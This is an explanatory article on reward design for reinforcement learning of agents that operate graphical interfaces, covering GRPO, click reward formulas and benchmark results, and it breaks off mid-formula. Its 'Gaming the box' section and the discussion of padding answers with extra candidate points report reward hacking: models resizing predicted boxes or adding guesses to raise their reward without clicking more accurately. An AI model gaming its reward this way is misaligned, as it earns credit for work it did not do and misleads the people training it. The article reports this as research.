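# Reward design and transfer in reinforcement learning for agents that operate graphical interfaces

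## How is a model trained to operate a computer, and where does reward enter?

A GUI agent is a model that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI). It receives a picture of the screen and responds with actions such as clicking at a position, typing text or scrolling. Companies have automated interfaces with scripts for decades, but a script relies on fixed coordinates or the internal names of buttons, and it breaks when a designer moves something. A GUI agent works from whatever is on the screen, so in principle it can use any program that a person can. That includes old hospital and bank software that can only be operated through its GUI. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* to argue for GUI agents over command-line agents.

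Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer chooses how to compute the reward, but the agent learns whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Whether the agent can apply what it learned to an app or website it wasn't trained on is a separate question, and is harder to measure.

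### The agent's loop

Take a phone and the instruction "Add a contact named Ana Ruiz with the number 555-0142". The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of the home screen. It outputs an action, say a tap at the point 540 pixels across and 1,830 down, where the Contacts icon sits. The phone carries out the tap, the app opens, and a new screenshot goes back to the agent. It taps the plus button and gets another screenshot. It taps the name field, types the name, taps the number field, types the number, taps Save. Then it issues one last action, which declares the task done, and the loop stops. (The loop also stops if the agent uses up its allotted steps.)

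A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first screen to the last action. Grounding is the step of turning a description such as "the plus button" into a pair of coordinates, and an agent that grounds poorly fails however well it plans.

Researchers model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, and Hu and colleagues use the standard form. At step $t$, the phone's state $s_t$ includes its contacts database, its network connection, and everything its apps hold in memory. The agent sees only an observation $o_t$, usually a screenshot, sometimes with a machine-readable list of the elements on it. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that runs real Android apps, provides both. The agent picks an action $a_t$, the phone moves to a new state (partly at random, since pages load at different speeds), and the step yields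 a reward $r_t$, which is often zero.

"Partially observable" means that the screenshot shows only some of the state. The contact form looks the same whether or not the phone already holds an Ana Ruiz, and a number that the agent read in a text message three screens ago is no longer visible. The agent therefore needs its history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$, as well as the current screen. The policy is the model seen as a rule that turns this history into a probability for each possible next action, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

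$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $H$ is the maximum number of steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. If the only reward is a 1 for completing the task and $\gamma$ is 1, then $J$ is the probability that the agent completes the task.

### Why copying people is not enough

The simpler way to train a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, which needs no reward. People perform tasks while software records every screen and action. Training then raises the probability that the model chooses the recorded action when given the corresponding screen.

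The weakness of imitation appears once the model acts by itself. Suppose it errs on 1% of the screens that occur in the recordings. If that rate held throughout a 20-step task, it would make 0.2 mistakes on average. But a model that taps the wrong icon may land in the call log, and if no demonstrator ever opened the call log, no recording shows how to leave it. The error rate there could be far above 1%. In the worst case, where a single mistake spoils every step that follows it, the model spoils about 2 of the 20 steps on average. Over 100 steps it spoils about 37, whereas a constant 1% error rate would give one mistake. Hu and colleagues, citing a 2011 analysis by Ross and colleagues, give the general result that with a per-step error of $\epsilon$, the worst-case cost can grow as $H^2\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task.

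Recordings also capture only one version of an app, so the next redesign makes some of them wrong. If a demonstrator takes a detour, the model learns to copy it, and nothing in the training favors the shorter route.

In reinforcement learning with a live environment, the agent trains on the screens its own actions lead to, including those it reaches by mistake. If it strays into the call log but finds its way back and saves the contact, the recovery is rewarded along with the other steps. This training requires a grader for the attempts and an environment where failed attempts do no harm, so the agent can't practise on somebody's actual phone. Hu and colleagues therefore treat reinforcement learning as a complement to SFT, and many of the methods they survey mix recorded data with live practice.

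### Three places to attach a reward

Reward can attach to a click, to a recorded step or to the whole task.

A click reward needs one screenshot and one instruction, such as "press Save", so no phone has to be running. The model outputs a point on the screen, and the reward depends on whether that point falls on the button.

A step reward is based on one moment in a human recording. Suppose the contact form is open and the name is filled in. The model proposes the next action, and the reward depends on how well it matches what the person did, which was to tap the number field. Training then moves to the next recorded screen whatever the model proposed, so the model still never encounters the consequences of a mistake. It can also lose reward for a correct action that differs from the recording. Entering the number before the name can produce the same contact, but the comparison marks that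 order as an error. Rawles and colleagues object to scoring agents against demonstrations because a task often has several correct paths and an agent in a live environment can detect and correct an error.

An outcome reward depends on whether the agent has reached the goal when it finishes, such as whether the phone now holds a contact named Ana Ruiz with the requested number. Any route to the goal earns the reward. The program or model that checks the result is called the verifier. Hu and colleagues argue that software suits this arrangement fairly well because an action tends to leave evidence, such as a changed database or a new web address, though they do not assume that the evidence is complete or impossible to game.

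Outcome reward is sparse because the agent receives only one number, often zero, at the end of a long sequence. Hu and colleagues put typical lengths at 50 to 200 steps. That looks high for the tests in common use, since Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, gives an average of about 30 tool calls for the desktop test OSWorld. Still, a single bit is little information for judging even 30 actions. Click and step rewards are denser, because every screen produces a number, and they are easy to compute, but they measure less directly whether the agent did what the user asked.

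### From a reward to a change in the model

A reward by itself does not tell the algorithm what to change. Most current methods for GUI agents use some version of the policy gradient, which adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

$\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected an action turned out. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in that situation, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude makes the update stronger. Imitation fits the same formula, with recorded actions in place of the model's own and every advantage fixed at 1, so it reinforces every recorded action and cannot penalize any.

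"Better than expected" requires an expectation. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually trains a second network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, does without the second network. It runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. For a group of rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

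$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Say the agent tries to add Ana Ruiz eight times and succeeds twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The update makes the actions in the two successful rollouts more likely and the actions in the six failed ones less likely, with three times as much weight on each success as on each failure. Other results from eight attempts give other weights:

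| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push. The top and bottom rows matter most in practice. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in these cases.

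On hard tasks, all eight attempts in a group often fail. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty fails all eight with probability $0.95^8$, about 66%. For an agent that succeeds one time in a hundred, the probability is 92%. This is a good reason to begin with SFT, because a model that already succeeds occasionally is more likely to produce successes to compare with its failures. It is also a reason to use denser rewards, which can distinguish a rollout that filled in the whole form but didn't save it from one that never reached the Contacts app.

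The comparison is fair only if all eight attempts start from the same state, because a phone that already has Ana Ruiz as a contact presents a different problem from one that does not. In AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues fix the device (an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13) and the version of each app, reset the clock to the same minute in October 2023 before each task, and give each task its own setup and cleanup code. Rollouts are also slow, because every action has to wait for the software to redraw the screen.

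GRPO also works for single clicks and recorded steps, where the group consists of several answers to one screenshot. For whole tasks, its basic form gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, so if the rollout succeeds, a wrong tap that the agent later corrected gets as much credit as the tap on Save.

### From toy web pages to current tests

Reinforcement learning for graphical interfaces predates current models. In 2017, Shi and colleagues introduced World of Bits, a platform for agents that use web pages by mouse and keyboard, and MiniWoB, a collection of tasks on small synthetic web pages. Large pretrained models later gave agents a much better starting point. In 2024, Anthropic opened a beta programme for computer use, which Fortune (2026) credits with pioneering the field. DeepSeek-R1 then showed how far reinforcement learning with checkable rewards could improve mathematical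 reasoning, and in 2025 a wave of research on GUI agents adopted its training methods, including GRPO.

Five tests supply most of the evidence on how well it works:

- ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding alone: the model sees a screenshot of professional software and has to point at the element that an instruction describes.
- AndroidControl is a set of recorded human demonstrations, 15,283 tasks in 833 apps and mobile websites by Rawles and colleagues' count, against which researchers score an agent one step at a time.
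- AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a running Android system, and a program inspects the device to see whether the agent succeeded.
- OSWorld does much the same for desktop computers, with 369 tasks and a checking script for each.
- Online-Mind2Web sends the agent to live public websites.

AndroidWorld's 116 tasks are templates with blanks for details such as a name or phone number. Different values for the blanks give each template a practically unlimited number of task instances, whereas an OSWorld task has a single fixed version.

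### Where scores stand

The best models now make few errors on isolated clicks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it launched in September 2026, reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from 76.9% for the company's previous model. AIGazine, a secondary source, reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web working from screenshots. The AndroidWorld paper's own best agent completed 30.6% of tasks, compared with 80.0% for people, but that result is from 2024 and doesn't show how well current agents perform.

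The climb in scores is clearest on OSWorld. When XLANG Lab released the test in April 2024, people could complete about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%, according to the lab's *OSWorld* page. XLANG Lab revised the test in July 2025 (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). On the revised version, OpenAI's specialised computer-use model scored 31.3% that month and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to a comparison by R&D World (2026). Fable 5 scored 86.0% in its official run in August. One agent framework, which can write code as well as click, has scored 90.2%.

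The claim that models have overtaken people compares model scores on the revised test with a human score from the original. Nearly all the official results come from a single run, and one model that the maintainers ran twice had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The table also omits how each company trained its model, so the rise in scores doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

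OSWorld 2.0, which followed in June 2026, is much harder and has only 108 tasks. A skilled person needs a median of roughly 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The grader checks about 27 separate points per task, and a task counts as complete only if every check passes. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

Scores have risen since then, but it is unclear by how much. Snorkel AI, which co-developed the test, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33% on the leaderboard on its *OSWorld 2.0* page, while Steel.dev quotes 31.43% for a Snorkel run of the same model. Steel.dev's figure for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is also lower, at 32.0% against 39.25%, so a difference in set-up seems more likely than chance. Steel.dev warns that test releases and graders vary between entries. Anthropic reports 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks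 and grading that it modified. The best agents of autumn 2026 probably complete between roughly a third and a little under half of the tasks. Newer models are already out, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use at lower cost.

Partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 are far higher than completion rates, and headlines sometimes mix up the two. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is the average share of checks passed on the subset of tasks that need no internet connection, so it isn't comparable to the 20.6% completion rate. Snorkel reports both measures for Claude Opus 5, which completed 44.33% of tasks and passed 77.67% of checks. On the tasks it failed to complete, the model therefore still passed about 60% of the checks on average. An outcome reward for complete success would score all of those attempts as zero.

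## How is a single click rewarded?

To reward a single click, a formula compares the model's answer with the coordinates of a box around the target. The answer is either a point or a box, and the centre of a predicted box becomes the click. (When the training data also contain typing and scrolling, the formula needs extra terms for the type of action and the text.)

Suppose the Save button spans 400 to 500 pixels across the screen and 200 to 240 pixels down, so its centre is at (450, 220). The model makes three attempts to click it, all at the right height. The first is at the centre, the second is at x = 497, 3 pixels inside the right edge, and the third is at x = 505, 5 pixels outside it. The first two press the button and the third misses.

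### The formulas

The hit reward is 1 if the click lands in the box and 0 if it doesn't, so the three clicks get 1, 1 and 0. ScreenSpot-Pro and similar tests count successes the same way, so the training reward matches the test metric exactly. But the click 5 pixels outside the button gets the same 0 as a click in the far corner of the screen.

If the model predicts a box, the reward can depend on how well that box overlaps the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

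$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

If the predicted boxes are the same size as the button and centred on the three clicks, their IoUs are 1, 0.36 and 0.29. Some designs give a reward of 1 for an IoU above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The click at 497 then gets a reward of 0 even though it presses the button, because a box of the button's size must be centred within 33 pixels of the button's centre for its IoU to exceed 0.5.

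Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, keep the zero outside the box but pay more for clicks near its centre:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \exp(-C d^2) & \text{inside the box} \\ 0 & \text{outside} \end{cases} \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{|x - c_x|}{w/2}, \frac{|y - c_y|}{h/2}\right)$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the box, $w$ and $h$ are its width and height, and $C$ is 4. The distance $d$ runs from 0 at the centre to 1 at every edge, whatever the shape of the box. The click at the centre earns a reward of 2. For the click at 497, $d$ is 47/50 = 0.94 and the reward is 1.03. The third click earns 0.

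A bell curve with no hard edge is the proposal of Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*. Their model predicts a box, and the first part of the reward depends on where its centre $(x, y)$ falls:

$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x - c_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y - c_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma_x = \alpha w,\ \sigma_y = \alpha h$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the spread for the Save button is 50 pixels horizontally and 20 vertically, and the three clicks receive rewards of 1, 0.64 and 0.55. The curve is narrow for a toolbar icon and wide for a large panel.

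The second part, coverage, treats the predicted and true boxes as two bell curves and measures how far they overlap:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{8}\,\Delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta - \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_p \det\Sigma_t}}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between the two centres, $\Sigma_p$ and $\Sigma_t$ contain the squared spreads of the predicted and true boxes, and $\Sigma$ is their average. The first term lowers the reward as the centres move apart. The second lowers it when the sizes differ. A perfectly centred box earns 0.8 if its width and height are both double or both half those of the button. For boxes of the right size, the three clicks earn 1, 0.90 and 0.86. Tang and colleagues add the two parts with equal weight.

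Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-C²*, mix the hit reward with a distance term:

$$R_{\text{click}} = 0.6 \cdot \text{hit} + 0.4 \cdot \exp\left(-\beta\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)^2\right), \qquad \beta = 2$$

The paper's appendix defines $d$ as the distance from the click to the nearest point of the box, so $d$ is zero for every click inside the box, and the first two clicks both earn 1. The paper doesn't define $\sigma$, the scale of the target, but any value of at least 20 pixels (half the button's height) gives the third click between 0.35 and 0.40. The full reward weights this click term at 0.6, the IoU of a separately predicted box at 0.3, and correct formatting at 0.1.

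| Reward | Centre | 3 px inside the edge | 5 px outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IoU, box of the right size | 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| IoU above 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| UI-AGILE | 2 | 1.03 | 0 |
| GUI-G², point and coverage | 2 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| GUI-C², click term | 1 | 1 | 0.35–0.40 |

### The same clicks inside a GRPO group

Under GRPO, these numbers matter only in comparison with one another. If the three clicks form a group, their advantages are:

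| Reward | Centre | 3 px inside the edge | 5 px outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| UI-AGILE | +1.21 | +0.02 | −1.24 |
| GUI-G², point and coverage | +1.38 | −0.43 | −0.95 |

The hit reward reinforces both correct clicks equally. UI-AGILE's formula barely changes the probability of the edge click, and GUI-G²'s formula lowers it, even though that click would have pressed the button.

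Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GTA1*, would probably consider a reward that favours the centre a fault. They criticise supervised fine-tuning for training the model to hit the exact centre when any point on the element would do, and a centre-seeking reward brings some of that back. Tang and colleagues defend the centre with data showing that people's taps cluster around the middle of their targets, but this doesn't prove that a model learns better by aiming there. A more practical defence is that the boxes in the training data are sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues note that animations and slow rendering can leave a box out of line with the element on the screenshot, and they discard examples whose box doesn't match anything that a separate detector finds. If the box is slightly off, a click at its centre still lands on the element, but a click 3 pixels from its edge may miss.

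The case for a graded reward is strongest when every click misses. If four clicks land 5, 20, 60 and 150 pixels beyond the target's right edge, the hit reward is zero for all of them, and the model learns nothing. GUI-G²'s point term gives them 0.55, 0.38, 0.09 and 0.0003, which become advantages of +1.34, +0.56, −0.75 and −1.15, so the update favours the nearer misses.

If four clicks all hit the button, at 0, 2, 4 and 6 pixels from the centre, their point rewards are 1, 0.9992, 0.9968 and 0.9928, a range of less than one hundredth. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these rewards into advantages of +1.00, +0.71, −0.14 and −1.57. The click 6 pixels off centre, on a button 100 pixels wide, is then discouraged more strongly than the click in the other group that missed the button by 150 pixels. The hit reward would have given all four clicks an advantage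 of zero. GUI-C² avoids most of this problem because its click term is flat inside the box and Li and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the last click's advantage under the Gaussian would be −0.004.

GRPO never differentiates the reward, so it doesn't use the gradient towards the target that both Tang and colleagues and Lian and colleagues attribute to the smooth curve. It needs the clicks in a group to earn noticeably different rewards, and a Gaussian doesn't provide that far from a small target. For an icon 20 pixels wide, a click 200 pixels away has a point reward of about $10^{-87}$ and, if the box is the right size, a coverage term of about $10^{-22}$. Both are negligible next to the small constant that implementations add to the denominator when normalizing rewards, so the reward is effectively zero except near the target.

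If all eight answers earn zero, Lian and colleagues crop the screenshot to 60% of its width and height, keeping the target inside, and let the model try again, up to four attempts in all. They choose the crop at random from several windows, because a crop centred on the target would teach the model to click the middle of the picture. Each training step used two examples, and in the first pass through the data only 61.8% of steps succeeded without a crop. Without cropping, between 19.1% and 38.2% of the examples would therefore have taught the model nothing.

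### Gaming the box

A model that answers with a box can raise its reward by changing the size of the box. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *GUI-G1* with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 900 examples, 300 each from mobile, web and desktop, and tracked its performance on ScreenSpot, an older click test on ordinary phone, desktop and web screens.

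Under the hit reward, accuracy rose but the predicted boxes shrank, and their overlap with the true boxes fell later in training. Under the IoU reward, the boxes grew and overlapped better, but accuracy fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute both trends to which samples earn higher rewards within a GRPO group. Small boxes tend to cover the core of the target, so their centres hit it more often, while large boxes tend to capture more of its area.

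The Save button shows how a larger box can increase the reward. Suppose the model's best guess for the centre is x = 510, which is 10 pixels off the button. A box of the right size has an IoU of 0.25. Widening the box to 220 pixels, so that it reaches the button's left edge, raises the IoU to 0.45 and nearly doubles the reward, even though the click still misses.

Growing boxes are worse than shrinking ones, since they came with less accurate clicks. Shrinking doesn't affect an agent that uses only the centre of its box, but it would cause unnecessary zooming in a system like GUI-C², which zooms in whenever the predicted box is small.

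Simply adding the two rewards didn't reliably fix the problem, because one could still dominate training. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a third term that compares the edges of the two boxes:

$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{a_1} + \frac{1}{a_2} + \frac{1}{a_3} + \frac{1}{a_4}}$$

Each $a$ is 1 minus the error of one edge, as a fraction of the screen's width or height. $R_{\text{box}}$ is the harmonic mean of the four values, so it equals 1 for a perfect box. It is a weak signal, because an otherwise perfect box whose right edge is 100 pixels out on a 1,920-pixel-wide screen still scores about 0.99. When it was the only reward, the model stopped producing answers in the right format. Zhou and colleagues suspect this was because even bad boxes earned a reward. When they added it to the other rewards, accuracy and overlap both improved in their training curves. Their final reward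 is hit + 0.25 IoU + 0.125 $R_{\text{box}}$.

GUI-G²'s coverage term also penalises boxes of the wrong size, but only reliably when the centre is roughly right. In the earlier example of a 20-pixel icon and a click 200 pixels away, a box of the right size earns almost nothing for coverage, while a box 400 pixels square around the same point earns about 0.08. If the formula works as written, a model that misses by a wide margin can therefore still increase its reward by predicting a larger box.

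### Do graded rewards improve accuracy?

In the most striking result for the Gaussian reward, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 examples with different rewards and tested it on ScreenSpot-v2, a version of ScreenSpot with corrected labels. The Gaussian reward gave 93.3% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the hit reward, 85.8% for the thresholded IoU reward, and 86.5% for those two together. When they gave the Gaussian reward only for clicks inside the box, accuracy was 88.4%, so most of the gain came from rewarding near misses. The point term alone reached 92.1% and the coverage term alone 90.2%, so both parts of the formula contributed. The spread had to scale with the element's size, since a fixed spread gave only 87.8%, about the same as the hit reward.

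There are reasons to doubt that the true advantage is 5.9 points. Tang and colleagues list the untrained model at 88.8%, so training with their hit reward on 100,000 examples made it slightly worse. Other groups have improved models with the same reward, which suggests that this baseline is weak. The paper also reports 91.4% for a variant whose spread is half the element's width and height, but that is the same setting as $\alpha$ = 0.5. Either the description is wrong or two runs of one setting differ by nearly two points. The paper also reports that the average distance to the target fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels under the Gaussian reward but fluctuated under the others, though this result is based on only ten examples.

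Lian and colleagues found a smaller effect from their centre bonus. In their ablation, which used the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL and 9,000 examples, the bonus improved the score on ScreenSpot-Pro by 10%, and retrying on cropped screenshots improved it by 12.4%. The paper's headline gains are relative, and if these are too, they come to about 3.5 and 4 points of the final 37.9% score. Both changes helped only slightly on ScreenSpot-v2, where the untrained model already did well.

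GTA1 is the main evidence on the other side. Yang and colleagues took UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model already specialised for operating interfaces, and trained it on 70,000 examples using only a hit reward. This raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 42.0% to 50.1%. When they added an IoU reward, the score was 42.2%, so nearly all of the gain from training was lost.

*GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained Qwen2.5-VL for 500 steps on about 2,000 examples, varying the reward and whether the model answered with a box or a point. On ScreenSpot, the model that answered with boxes scored 79.9% with a thresholded IoU reward and 81.6% with a continuous one. The model that answered with points scored 82.7% when rewarded for landing within 80 pixels of the target's centre and 83.4% with the hit reward. Supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps gave 82.6%,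 so whether reinforcement learning beat imitation in this set-up depended on the choice of reward.

| Experiment | Starting model and data | Test | Hit reward | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 100,000 examples | ScreenSpot-v2 | 87.4% | Gaussian 93.3%; Gaussian inside the box only 88.4%; IoU above 0.5 85.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 70,000 examples | ScreenSpot-Pro | 50.1% | Hit plus IoU 42.2% |
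| Kang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, about 2,000 examples | ScreenSpot | 83.4% | Within 80 px 82.7%; IoU 81.6%; IoU above 0.5 79.9% |

The starting model and data are the same within each row, so the comparisons within each paper are fair. The best-supported finding about click rewards is that the hit reward beat the overlap rewards in all three papers. The evidence that the full Gaussian reward beats a hit reward comes only from Tang and colleagues, the one group of the three that tested a Gaussian. They didn't run that comparison on ScreenSpot-Pro, where a reward for near misses should help most because the targets are small and the untrained model usually misses.

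### Too much optimisation

A policy that chases reward too hard can drift away from the abilities it started with. The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Kang and colleagues argue that a fixed brake is too weak exactly where it matters, on answers with a high reward, and they make it proportional to the reward:

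$$J_i = A_i - \frac{r_i}{m}\,\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage, $r_i$ the reward of the answer, $m$ = 2 the highest possible reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The fraction $r_i/m$, called the Adversarial KL Factor, scales the penalty, so an answer with the full reward of 2 gets the whole penalty and an answer with no reward gets none.

With the default penalty of $\beta$ = 0.04, accuracy on ScreenSpot was 83.4%. It was 84.7% with no penalty, 85.6% with a very light one ($\beta$ = 0.0001), and 87.4% with the light penalty and the new factor. Taken at face value, the factor adds 1.8 points.

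The hit reward's 0.7-point lead over the 80-pixel rule is hard to trust given the larger, unexpected swings in their other results. With the factor and $\beta$ lowered to 0.000001, accuracy fell to 77.5%, compared with 84.7% with no penalty. A penalty that small is almost the same as none, so the 7-point gap suggests that training was unstable. Sampling eight answers per example instead of the usual six also lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, although a larger group should give a better estimate of the mean.

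### When the model aims at the wrong thing

All the formulas so far concern precision, but a model can also click precisely on the wrong icon. *InfiGUI-G1* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the instruction "Use the camera to search for an object". The right target is Google Lens, but a model that doesn't know this keeps tapping the Camera icon. All the samples in a group are then the same confident mistake, and the hit reward for each is zero. A Gaussian reward wouldn't help much either, because at best it would favour taps on the side of the Camera icon nearer to Google Lens.

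Their remedy is to let the model list several candidate points in one answer. If the answer contains $N$ points and the first correct one is in position $k$, the accuracy reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{N k}} & \text{if any point hits} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{N} & \text{if none does} \end{cases}$$

A single correct point earns a reward of 1. Two points earn 0.71 if the first one hits and 0.5 if only the second does. A single wrong point earns −1 and two wrong points earn −0.5, so the penalty for failure shrinks as the model proposes more points.

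This encourages the model to give several points when it is uncertain and only one when it is confident. If the first point has a better than 84% chance of being right, giving it alone always has a higher expected reward than adding a second. If the chance is below 63%, two points are better on average even when the second has no chance of hitting, because adding it halves the penalty for a miss. The reward therefore encourages padding. Liu and colleagues block one form of it by setting the reward to −1 if any three points lie on a straight line, which stops the model from sweeping across the screen. However, the rule can't apply to an answer with only two points, and the trained models gave about two points on average.

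The experiment has a good control, a plain reinforcement learning baseline trained on the same data. The test counted only the first point in each answer, so the model got no extra chances. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 45.2% for the 3B model and from 47.6% to 51.9% for the 7B model. The standard deviation over five runs was below half a percentage point for both. On UI-Vision, which covers a wide range of desktop applications, the gains were smaller, from 19.4% to 22.0% for the 3B model and from 24.1% to 26.1% for the 7B model.

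A well-tuned plain reward can evidently do as well as a Gaussian one on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 7B baseline scored 47.6% with a plain reward, while GUI-G²'s 7B model scored 47.5% with a Gaussian reward. The two models were trained on different data, so the Gaussian may still help.

### Should the model reason before it clicks?

Early GUI agents trained with DeepSeek-R1's methods also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and received a format reward for doing so. For isolated clicks, this mostly lowers accuracy. Tang and colleagues trained their model both ways and got 88.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 with reasoning and 93.3% without it. Removing the reasoning also cut the average output from 130 tokens to 16. In GTA1, adding the format reward lowered the ScreenSpot-Pro score from 50.1% to 46.9%, but raised the ScreenSpot-v2 score slightly, from 92.4% to 93.2%.

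Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier model, InfiGUI-R1-3B, was less accurate when its reasoning was longer, especially when the target was text. This is weaker evidence, because a model may write more about hard examples. They also point out that standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and wrong answers grow longer during training. Replacing the length with a constant raised their ScreenSpot score from 82.3% to 83.2%.

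Reasoning helps when the model has to decide what to do as well as where to click. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, the version without reasoning was slightly better at clicking but much worse on AndroidControl, where the model has to choose the next action in a recorded task. As a compromise, they reward short reasoning. On click examples, a thought of 120 to 200 characters earns the full reward, which falls smoothly to zero at 50 and 300 characters, and the model gets it only if the click hits. On other actions, the thought can be any length. This version clicked more accurately than the one with unrestricted reasoning and did about as well on AndroidControl. The unrestricted version took 1.7 times as long to train.

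Yang and colleagues saw a similar split when they trained a 7B model on AndroidControl with and without reasoning. The two versions were about equally good at locating targets in that dataset. On AndroidWorld, where the prompt also contained the goal and the history of the task, reasoning raised the success rate from 39% to 44%, a difference of only about six of the 116 tasks. Still, both results are consistent with reasoning helping when the model has to decide what to press, as in "Add Ana Ruiz to my contacts". An instruction like "Press Save" leaves nothing to work out, so reasoning only puts more text between the screenshot and the answer.

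### Where ScreenSpot-Pro stands

| Model | 3B | 7B | 32B | What the click training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-G1 | 37.1% | | | Hit, IoU and box size |
| UI-AGILE | 37.9% | 44.0% | | Hit with a centre bonus |
| GUI-G² | | 47.5% | | Gaussian point and coverage |
| GTA1 | | 50.1% | 63.6% | Hit |
| InfiGUI-G1 | 45.2% | 51.9% | | Several candidate points |
| GUI-C² | 46.4% | 50.8% | | Hit, distance and IoU, with zooming |

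Li and colleagues claim that GUI-C² has the best result among comparable 7B models, but their comparison omits InfiGUI-G1, which scored about a point higher. At 3B, GUI-C² is narrowly ahead. Its nearest rival in their comparison, GUI-Eyes, scored 44.8% and is also a 2026 model that learns to call a cropping tool. All of these are small research models and score far below GPT-6 Astra's 92.7%.

The table is a poor guide to which reward is best, because the starting models and training data differ between rows. The test set-up also varies. The same untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 16.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro in the tables of Tang and colleagues and Li and colleagues, 22.7% in Lian and colleagues', 23.9% in Zhou and colleagues' and 25.9% in Yang and colleagues'. These scores differ by almost 10 points, which is more than most of the gaps between the trained models.

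On these large screens, zooming also matters more than most changes to the reward. ScreenSpot-Pro uses screenshots of up to 3,840 by 2,160 pixels from 23 professional applications, and many targets are tiny. When Lian and colleagues cropped each screenshot to a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel region that always contained the target, the accuracy of the existing model UGround-V1-7B rose from 31.6% to 56.0% without further training. A real agent doesn't know where to crop, so GUI-C² relies on its own first guess. It predicts a click and a box, zooms in around the click if the box is small, predicts again, and may zoom once more.

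Each zoom has its own reward. If $S_t$ is the click reward after stage $t$ and $S_{\text{best}}$ is the best from the earlier stages, the model earns

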